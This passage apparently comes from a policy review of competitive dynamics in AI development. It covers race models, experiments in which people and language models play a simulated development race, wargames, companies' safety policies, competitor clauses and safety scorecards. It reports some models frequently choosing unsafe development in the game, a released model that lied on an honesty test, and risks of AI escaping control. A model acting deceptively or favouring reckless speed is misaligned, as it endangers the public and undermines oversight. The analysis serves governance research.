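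The model also assumes that only careful firms punish and that they punish only careless ones. But a real company benefits when any competitor slows down, careful or careless. The paper acknowledges that firms may interfere with rivals for selfish reasons but leaves those cases out, so it can't show how often supposed safety sanctions would hit careful firms.

Developers can instead reward careful rivals with knowledge, staff or other support. In the model, a developer gives up some speed to make a careful partner faster. This improves safety only if the partner gains more speed than the giver loses. If the giver loses 1.5 units and the partner gains 3, the threshold at which careful conduct beats carelessness falls from 78 to 44 percent. Givers remain rare because a careful firm that accepts gifts but gives none always does better than a giver. Even so, the presence of givers helps careful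 conduct spread. Rewards don't slow development when the risk is low, so Han and colleagues prefer them when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. They favour sanctions for technologies with a known high risk, such as new aircraft.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports an earlier finding by Stafford and Trager that the leader in an AI race can gain by sharing some technology with a weaker competitor if that competitor leaves the race, provided the two aren't too close in capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes an intermediary that arranges deals in which laboratories share computing power and data, and charges a fee to cover the extra danger from faster progress. Laboratories stay honest because cheating could exclude them from profitable deals later. This mechanism doesn't rely on a rival accepting losses to punish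 a cheater, but it works only if laboratories expect to want many more deals.

Prior agreements address some of the problems with punishment. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who can agree before a race to take precautions in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only a signatory that breaks it can be punished. A developer that refuses to sign can skip precautions without being punished, but its rival then skips them too.

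At low risk, developers that openly refuse to sign take over, so the agreement doesn't suppress useful speed. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers sign, keep their word and punish cheats. The agreement works because the promise is conditional, so a developer that refuses to sign can't exploit a careful partner. At higher risks, careful conduct spreads without an agreement. With a setback risk of 60 percent, agreements with punishment lead to less unsafe development than punishment alone for most of the punishment strengths tested.

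Signing an agreement does little to restrain developers if they can break it without punishment. When punishment slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign and then rush anyway. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead. Punishment by an outside institution gives similar results without slowing a rival, but the institution still has to detect the breach. Developers in these models see unsafe conduct by the next round, so they don't face the months of hidden progress that Fudenberg and Koh worry about.

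### More firms, outsiders and disagreement about risk

Rivals can restrain each other even when there are more than two of them. In the *Racing to Ruin* model without delays or irrational rivals, the upper limit on how far firms push the technology also holds for larger groups. A firm racing alone would prefer to stop. When two firms are racing, either can therefore stop, expecting the other to see this and stop too, and the same logic extends to each additional firm. But this reasoning requires every firm to be rational and to believe that the others are. If a company is 90 percent sure that each of four rivals is rational, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 66 percent sure that all four are.

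More firms also means more chances to leave punishment to somebody else. Han and colleagues model agreements between pairs of firms and leave larger groups to future work. Market structure may add to the problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, firms put more into speed, and disaster becomes more likely if one of them succeeds. Above a critical market size, firms race even though success has a negative expected value.

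*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a bleaker result for many actors. Under its conditions, the only equilibrium is for all of them to accelerate. But that equilibrium is for a single round, so it leaves out the later responses that sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The paper's practical objections, such as the difficulty of detecting covert training runs, are harder to dismiss.

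A strong developer outside the agreement is a bigger obstacle than a large membership. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that danger depends only on the most capable firm. If two firms pace while an equally capable third races, the danger is the same as if all three raced, so the two give up profit for nothing. Pacing does gain time if the outsider starts behind. With *g* = 0.4, an outsider one year of full-speed development behind needs about 1.7 years to catch up with the pacing firms.

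An outsider may also make the members less cautious. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, a danger that persists after firms stop can prolong the race, because firms that already face a high risk have less future profit to protect. Danger from an outsider could have the same effect, since the members can't remove it by stopping.

A laggard may have good reasons to race even if the leader has good reasons to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race toward superintelligence, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The catastrophe has to be more harmful for the laggard to pause than for the leader to. When the harm falls between these two thresholds, a leader that expects to stay ahead may pause, but the laggard sees the leader's caution as a chance to overtake. The laggard would race even if it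 were certain that the leader would keep a promise to pause, so trust isn't enough. The leader would have to make racing less attractive to the laggard or offer it something in return for pausing.

Companies that disagree about the danger face a similar problem. In the worked example, suppose one firm believes the hazard is 0.10 and its equally capable rival believes it is 0.03. If both switched from racing to pacing, the worried firm would expect to gain 2.4 years of current profit and the sceptic would expect to lose 3.4, so the worried firm can't offer enough to persuade the sceptic. If the sceptic races, the worried firm will race too, despite believing that the race has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster within ten years, because its hazard estimate is below the upper cutoff of 0.12.

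Better evidence could change this if it raised the sceptic's estimate above 0.06. However, a competitor's warning also gives some indication of its progress, as in Ding's model, so evidence from a laboratory outside the race would give the sceptic less reason to speed up.

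## Experiments with people and language models playing a development race

Race models assume that players work out, or gradually learn, which choice has the highest payoff. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people play by paying them to compete in a version of the race that Han and colleagues had modeled earlier. The players hardly reacted to a large difference in danger, but they seemed to react to each other.

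### A paid race between strangers

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and matched them in anonymous pairs. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Each player then saw the other's choice and how far both companies had advanced.

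The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 percent risk if the maximum was 60 percent. Losers faced no risk of a setback, however they had played.

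Suppose that each player makes the same choice in every round. The paper's formulas then give these average earnings:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does, and both players earn slightly more if both choose it than if both choose Safe. At 60 and 90 percent, the choice between Safe and Unsafe is an assurance game, because each player does best by matching the other. When the maximum risk is 60 percent, a player needs to be about 68 percent sure that the rival will choose Safe before choosing it too. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the player needs to be only 3 percent sure.

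### What the players did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice of gambles before the race, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe in 56 percent of decisions at both risk levels, and people who picked riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe in the race.

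The rules may explain part of the first result, because the incentive to choose Unsafe once was almost as strong in the more dangerous version. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe round put a player half a step ahead, which was enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race, choosing Unsafe once earned about 103 units on average at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 99 at 90 percent, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

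After seeing these results, the researchers added the version with a maximum risk of 10 percent. Its players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, and a simple comparison shows that this is significantly more than in the other two versions. But 69 percent of these players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version, and the difference is not significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

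The paper's best-known findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed and which are therefore more likely to pick up chance patterns. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs, from the second round onward, and estimate how a player's choice depended on what had just happened. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had done so in the previous round. The coefficient is between 0.607 and 0.640 in the two fullest regressions, so the odds of an Unsafe choice were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65 percent of the time. These figures apply when the player had just chosen Safe and neither company was far ahead.

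The strength of this effect depends on the statistical method. In the preregistered mixed-effects model, the coefficient falls to 0.28, or odds about 1.3 times as high, and narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). That model accounts for differences between pairs in their general level of risk-taking, which may explain some of the larger estimate. Even the fullest regressions leave most of the variation in players' choices unexplained, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the link between one round and the next as causal.

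The evidence that falling behind makes players take risks is weaker, although the paper takes its title from this idea. In the fullest regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it is no longer significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices (*p* = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, being further behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of another Unsafe choice.

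The game also gave players who were behind a special reason to choose Unsafe. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could take the higher pay in each round without risk. A real company that trails its rivals can still cause an accident and suffer the consequences, so the experiment probably exaggerates how willing such companies are to take risks.

### Copying and restraint

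To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. One always chooses Safe and another always chooses Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's previous move, but "Conditionally Safe" starts with Safe and "Conditionally Antisocial Safe" starts with Unsafe. As in Han and colleagues' earlier models, players tend to adopt the strategy of whoever earns more, and a few switch strategies at random.

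When players reliably copy successful strategies, the winning strategy depends on the maximum risk. Always Unsafe dominates at 10 percent, the copier that opens with Unsafe at 60 percent, and the copier that opens with Safe at 90 percent. Always Safe never lasts, because a rival that plays Unsafe once and then plays Safe beats it by half a step. The copier that opens with Safe succeeds at 90 percent partly because it loses the race to an Unsafe rival by half a step, so it keeps its payoff from each round while the rival faces the setback.

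This version of the model predicts that players choose Unsafe about 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three risk levels, but people chose it 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time. The researchers got a much better fit by assuming that players copy success only weakly. At the best-fitting setting, a player who meets someone earning 50 units more adopts that person's strategy only 62 percent of the time. With this much noise, the population keeps a mixture of all four strategies, so the fit is only weak evidence that people used those strategies.

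The model is more useful for showing how copying can sustain either safe or unsafe play, depending on how the players begin. Two copiers who both open with Safe stay Safe for the whole race and earn 59 units each. Two who both open with Unsafe stay Unsafe, and at a maximum risk of 60 percent they earn 27 units each. If one opens with Safe and the other with Unsafe, they swap moves every round.

If AI companies copy one another in this way, a customer or supplier that persuaded one developer to be more careful could also make that developer's rivals less likely to rush, even without dealing with them. But a lapse by one developer could make its rivals more likely to rush.

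The players' actual choices give less reason to expect restraint. By the registered model's estimates, a typical player in a level race chose Unsafe about 62 percent of the time after both players had chosen Safe, so mutual caution seldom lasted. A rival's caution had more influence on players who had just chosen Unsafe. They chose Unsafe again about 61 percent of the time if the rival had also chosen Unsafe, but only 47 percent if the rival had chosen Safe.

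People's reasons for copying also matter, but the experiment can't show what they were. Some may have been returning good or bad treatment, as people often do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Others may have rushed only because a fast rival was about to overtake them. A careful company could influence a rival of the first kind from any position in the race, but would have much less influence on the second kind once the company had fallen too far behind to pose a threat.

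Players also learned of a rival's move immediately and with certainty. If a company trains models in secret, its rivals have nothing to copy until the work becomes public. Fudenberg and Koh worry about this delay.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same two-company race, each against a copy of itself. Fernández Domingos and Han are co-authors, so the study is more an extension of their work than an independent check. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most of these are small, cheap models, although the paper's full title includes the word "frontier".

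Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 percent for the Gemini models.

The models also differed in how they responded to danger. These are the shares of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for people, from the second round on, and for the five models whose full figures the paper gives:

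| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with risk. It chose Unsafe in almost every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest. Two identical players who stick to one choice throughout earn the most by always choosing Unsafe at the lowest risk and never choosing it at the highest.

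GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but Pham and colleagues show that different facts predicted its choices. They trained a statistical classifier to predict each population's choices from the state of the race and measured how much it relied on each fact. For people, the rival's previous move accounted for 48 percent of the predictive weight. For GPT-5.4-nano it accounted for 7 percent, and no single fact dominated. GPT-5-nano's choices depended mostly on how far ahead or behind it was, and those of two Gemini models mostly on the stated risk. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people, with 51 percent of the weight on the rival's previous move. Claude Opus 5's figure of 43 percent overstates the rival's influence. Both copies of the model reacted to the risk level in the same way, so each copy's last move matched what the other was going to do anyway.

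People also varied much more among themselves. The researchers grouped the first five rounds of every race by similarity and found eleven common patterns. The human players showed all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 showed only two, both of which began with each side playing Safe.

An instruction in the prompt could outweigh all of this. The researchers told models that their company's executive had one of six attitudes to risk. In the models they tested this way, switching from the most cautious attitude to the most daring raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference to their choices. A model's play in this game depends heavily on how the user describes the company, so it is a poor guide to how a real company's managers would act.

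Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, using only the two GPT nano models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 16, 27 and 22 percent of decisions respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano in 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with more competitors, contrary to what some race models predict. But there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of companies, and adding companies also changed the pay for each round. GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was last (33 percent) than when it led or shared the lead (20 percent), as the falling-behind account suggests. The order reversed when the prompt described a daring executive. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because frequent Unsafe choices had put those companies in the lead.

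It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The main comprehension test used a different, weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly only 17 percent. Its choices could also change when the researchers replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, depending on which letter meant which. The larger models may well have understood the game better, but how often they chose Unsafe isn't enough to show that.

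### Role-playing companies and governments

Neither experiment let players talk, make agreements or hide what they were doing. Players do all three in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began developing in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) presents the reflections of the game's three senior facilitators on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

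Players usually form four teams, which represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, a team devises up to two policy actions and decides how to spend its research capacity, openly or in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens. If a team builds an AI powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll helps decide whether the AI is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

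When teams made all their research public, the companies almost always ended up racing. Companies close to the final technology tended to ignore safety until the last moment or ask governments to help pay for it. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from finishing. Such attacks are a much more destructive way for rivals to restrain each other than any of the four channels of peer pressure.

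Players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one party usually broke the agreement. In one example in the paper, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then continues in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and eventually agreed on strict verification. Teams seldom prioritised audits of AI laboratories.

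These games look more realistic than the paid experiment, but they are weaker evidence about real companies. Nobody varied one feature of the game while holding the others fixed, so the reports can't show that secrecy or weak verification caused the broken agreements. The rules also encouraged teams to break agreements. Teams had their own victory conditions, and after a treaty the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it wanted to comply or defect, which doesn't happen to companies that sign real agreements.

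The same three facilitators helped design the game, judged what the players' actions achieved and wrote up their own impressions. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper mostly describes how common events were with words such as "often" rather than counts. Many players came from groups already worried about AI risk, and only four of the games were for AI companies.

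In these exercises, teams often condemned other teams' unethical conduct in public while secretly breaking rules themselves, but the facilitators don't report whether the criticism ever changed what a rival did. In the paid race and its language-model version, players couldn't criticise or punish a rival, and there were no suppliers or customers to cut off a careless company. An Unsafe choice put only the player's own earnings at risk, so players had no reason to fear a reckless rival's accidents or to protect the public.

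No real firm took part in either race. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding commitments, monitoring and a coordinated slowdown to later experiments. Adding a paying customer who could leave after an Unsafe round would also test pressure from partners.

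## What published safety policies and scorecards show

AI companies publish frontier safety policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test their models for and what they do when they find one. Comparing these policies shows which promises spread from one company to others. In several policies, companies also explain how a rival's conduct could change their own safeguards.

### Which promises spread

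METR proposed the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed later that year and Google DeepMind in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), these three already had detailed policies when sixteen companies at the AI Seoul Summit, an intergovernmental meeting held that May, promised to write them. The 2025 edition counts twelve published policies and checks each for nine elements.

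The three early adopters' policies contain all nine. The nine companies that came later were more selective:

| Element | Later policies that include it (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 9 |
| Some form of oversight | 9 |
| Plans to update the policy | 9 |
| Security against theft of the model | 8 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 6 |
| Conditions for halting release | 6 |
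| A timetable for testing | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 5 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full capabilities | 4 |

Among the later adopters, only Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 have made all the promises METR counts. Promises of oversight and updates, which METR counts even when they are only intentions, require little of a company, and every company made them. Fewer companies made promises that could stop a project or require thorough testing. Security and release safeguards can be expensive, but they also protect a company's property and reputation, so it has reasons to want them whatever its rivals do. METR's count doesn't measure how strong each promise is.

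The policies cover some dangers more consistently than others. Eleven of the twelve cover chemical or biological weapons. Only six, including all three early policies, cover AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic (2026) says its own safety policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months". It counts this as a success for its "race to the top", its term for getting companies to compete on safe practice. That account fits OpenAI better than Google DeepMind, whose policy came eight months after Anthropic's and in the same month as the Seoul summit.

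The timing suggests that governments mattered more for the later adopters. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published in February 2025, when the Seoul signatories' policies were due. xAI (now SpaceXAI) published a draft that month. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes it as mostly placeholders and notes that the fuller version came six months late. Copying alone would not obviously explain why so many companies published in the month of the deadline.

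Early adopters may have influenced their rivals indirectly, by giving governments something specific to ask for. But by METR's count, at least eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025 still had no policy. A public promise and their rivals' example were not enough to make those companies adopt one. California law now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, so new policies will be even weaker evidence of peer pressure.

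### Permission to relax

Some companies' policies also include a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparable system with weaker ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found that at least six companies' policies explicitly or implicitly allowed them to judge their own risks against competitors' models.

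Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception to cover any case where another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and make the case for regulation to the US government.

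OpenAI added a stricter clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It applies when another developer has a system with "High" capability, which significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, or "Critical" capability, which opens new ones. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the developer lacks comparable safeguards. It can then lower its own in that area only if it:

- judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
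- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's
- shares information to support that claim.

The third condition limits how far standards can fall. If every company had OpenAI's clause, they could all lower their safeguards towards the most careless developer's level, but none could use the clause to go below it. Anthropic's clause had no such limit. Even under OpenAI's clause, the most careless developer could weaken its safeguards again and the others could follow. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

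The other four companies are less explicit. Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy allows weaker security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Under Meta's policy, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a feared attack would not happen without "this particular model". If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's might never reach the threshold, and Meta would not need to decide to relax any requirements. Microsoft and Amazon consider how much help a model gives beyond existing tools, which may include rivals' models.

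Companies defend these clauses by arguing that one developer's safeguards achieve little if the same dangerous help is available elsewhere. Blocking a terrorist's request for instructions may not prevent an attack if a rival's unguarded model provides them. Williams and colleagues suggest that companies may also worry about the cost and delay of safeguards their rivals don't have, although none of the policies gives this reason.

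Such a clause could even discourage carelessness, as the threats in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. But that depends on companies seeing what their rivals are doing, and Williams and colleagues doubt that AI companies can.

### Why matching a rival can raise the total risk

A company has to know that a rival's model is as dangerous as its own before it can safely relax its safeguards. Companies struggle to determine how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used stronger safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't determine whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. A rival with only public test results and announcements would know less.

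Safeguards are hard to compare too, because companies keep some of them secret and different techniques can work equally well. A company under commercial pressure also has a motive to conclude that its rival's safeguards are weaker than its own.

Even if the company is right about both, an unsafe model causes more accidents when more people use it. Suppose that a chatbot with weak safeguards seriously harms one user in a million, and one with strong safeguards harms one in ten million. A careless company with 10 million users harms 10 people, and a careful company with 500 million users harms 50. If the careful company lowers its standards to match, the total number of people harmed rises from 60 to 510. So a company with very few customers could give a much larger one an excuse to do far more damage.

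The same problem applies to AI systems that might escape human control, because each new dangerous system adds another chance of disaster. If two systems each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 percent.

The companies' reasoning is most convincing for deliberate misuse, since an attacker needs only one unguarded model. But Williams and colleagues point out that the attacker may not know about that model or may find it hard to use. Two models with different strengths can also be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone.

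Competitor clauses could also lower standards across the industry. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second may use its clause to do the same, and a third can then cite both as careless rivals. The decline can also be gradual. If ten companies in turn each accept a 5 percent increase in the total risk because it seems small, the risk ends up 63 percent higher.

Williams and colleagues cite no case of a company using its clause, so their argument is about incentives rather than documented harm. They also describe reasons for companies not to use the clause. Customers may trust a company less if it weakens its safeguards, and a court may be less willing to accept that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

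### Anthropic gives up acting alone

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained an unusually strong promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

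Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stronger measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

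Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it changed its policy because it expected a race between careful and careless companies, not because a particular rival had forced it to.

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model in some circumstances. In version 3.0, that meant roughly a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one. The policy describes three scenarios:

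- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes that it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors with such models have strong safeguards.** Anthropic must delay until its own are at least as good, as far as it can tell.
- **A competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost.** It must make "a significant effort" to match the safeguard but need not delay.

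If the race is close and even one of the leading competitors is careless, neither duty to delay applies. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it had grounds to use the competitor clause. Now it has to delay only if it has evidence that it is ahead or that its rivals are being cautious, and it admits that it often won't know enough to tell which scenario applies. The third scenario is closer to a race to the top, since Anthropic must improve when a rival does.

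Anthropic softened the change slightly in April 2026, adding that it might also pause in cases outside these scenarios. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still current in early December, the company writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases, which is only a promise to consider it. But Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, so the company will sometimes hold models back without a binding promise to do so.

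Anthropic gave reasons for the rewrite besides competition. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, that governments were acting slowly, and that no company could by itself achieve some of the security planned for later models. Gallagher cites Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

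Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that competition and the old rules together put great pressure on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because passing a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. His explanation is more credible than a simple appeal to competition because he also admits a weakness in Anthropic's own testing. It suggests that a strict promise can make a company's test results less trustworthy if no other company in the race makes one.

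Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with risk reports every three to six months, reviewed by outsiders in some cases, and a list of safety goals that it doesn't treat as binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of these goals almost three months early when it finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards in October 2026. But Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal didn't require it to give up any competitive advantage.

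### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies also interpret their own policies. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to these policies and alleged breaches of them. She reports that xAI's August 2025 policy ruled out releasing a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on one honesty test. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

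In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Critics argued that OpenAI's policy therefore required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. No outside body had the power to settle the dispute before the release. It is hard for rivals and customers to punish a breach if a company can interpret its own rules.

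Scorecards are meant to compare companies systematically. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) graded sixteen companies on the eight commitments the White House negotiated in 2023, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

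A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its models. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, but rivals have little reason to match a commitment that nobody outside the company can check.

### The AI Safety Index

The most detailed recent comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety policies and current harms. It also surveyed the companies, and five responded.

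Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. They judged companies against fixed standards rather than against one another, but each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
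| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

One passage of the index lists OpenAI as a C+, but its score is just below 2.3, the value of a C+. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. The best companies received only a D+ for existential safety, which covers their preparations for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

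Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety policy and doing more testing. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers criticised it for gaps in its testing and for reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of others, including minors. Some of these changes in rank may be due to the method, though. The institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military work, a new reviewer had joined the panel, and xAI had not answered the survey.

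The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". That retreat can't have caused all of the damage, because OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. Anthropic's broader clause came six months before OpenAI's and may have set an example, but the order of events doesn't prove that OpenAI copied it, just as it didn't prove copying for the policies themselves.

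Mistral, a French company, objected to being ranked last in the index. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, it argues that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models, which customers can download, modify and run themselves. Customers can add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine the models. Mistral also sees a danger in a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else.

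This is a fair objection to some of the indicators. For example, a company can't easily stop customers from removing safeguards from a model they have downloaded. But Mistral could publish a safety policy or a whistleblowing procedure without closing its models. It had published neither, and it hadn't answered the survey.

Axios also points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This probably affects how harshly the reviewers grade companies more than how they rank them, since the top-ranked companies published much more evidence than the lowest-ranked ones.

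It is harder to tell whether the index changes what companies do. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that it was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that the survey responses showed companies cared. But answering a survey takes little effort, and Tegmark has an interest in the index's success. The institute gives no example of a company that changed a release decision because of a grade.

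### What disclosure can't reveal

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety practices from poor transparency. It has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it can't assess how much the companies spend to protect their models from theft. A safety culture that discourages bad decisions before anyone writes them down is also hard to grade from documents.

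The largest gap concerns models that companies use internally before release. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use, and it said that outsiders did not finish testing until after a period of "broad internal use". The index then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. The criticism seems justified, but companies that disclosed nothing avoided it. A scorecard can therefore give companies a reason to disclose less, although reviewers also gave credit for openness elsewhere.

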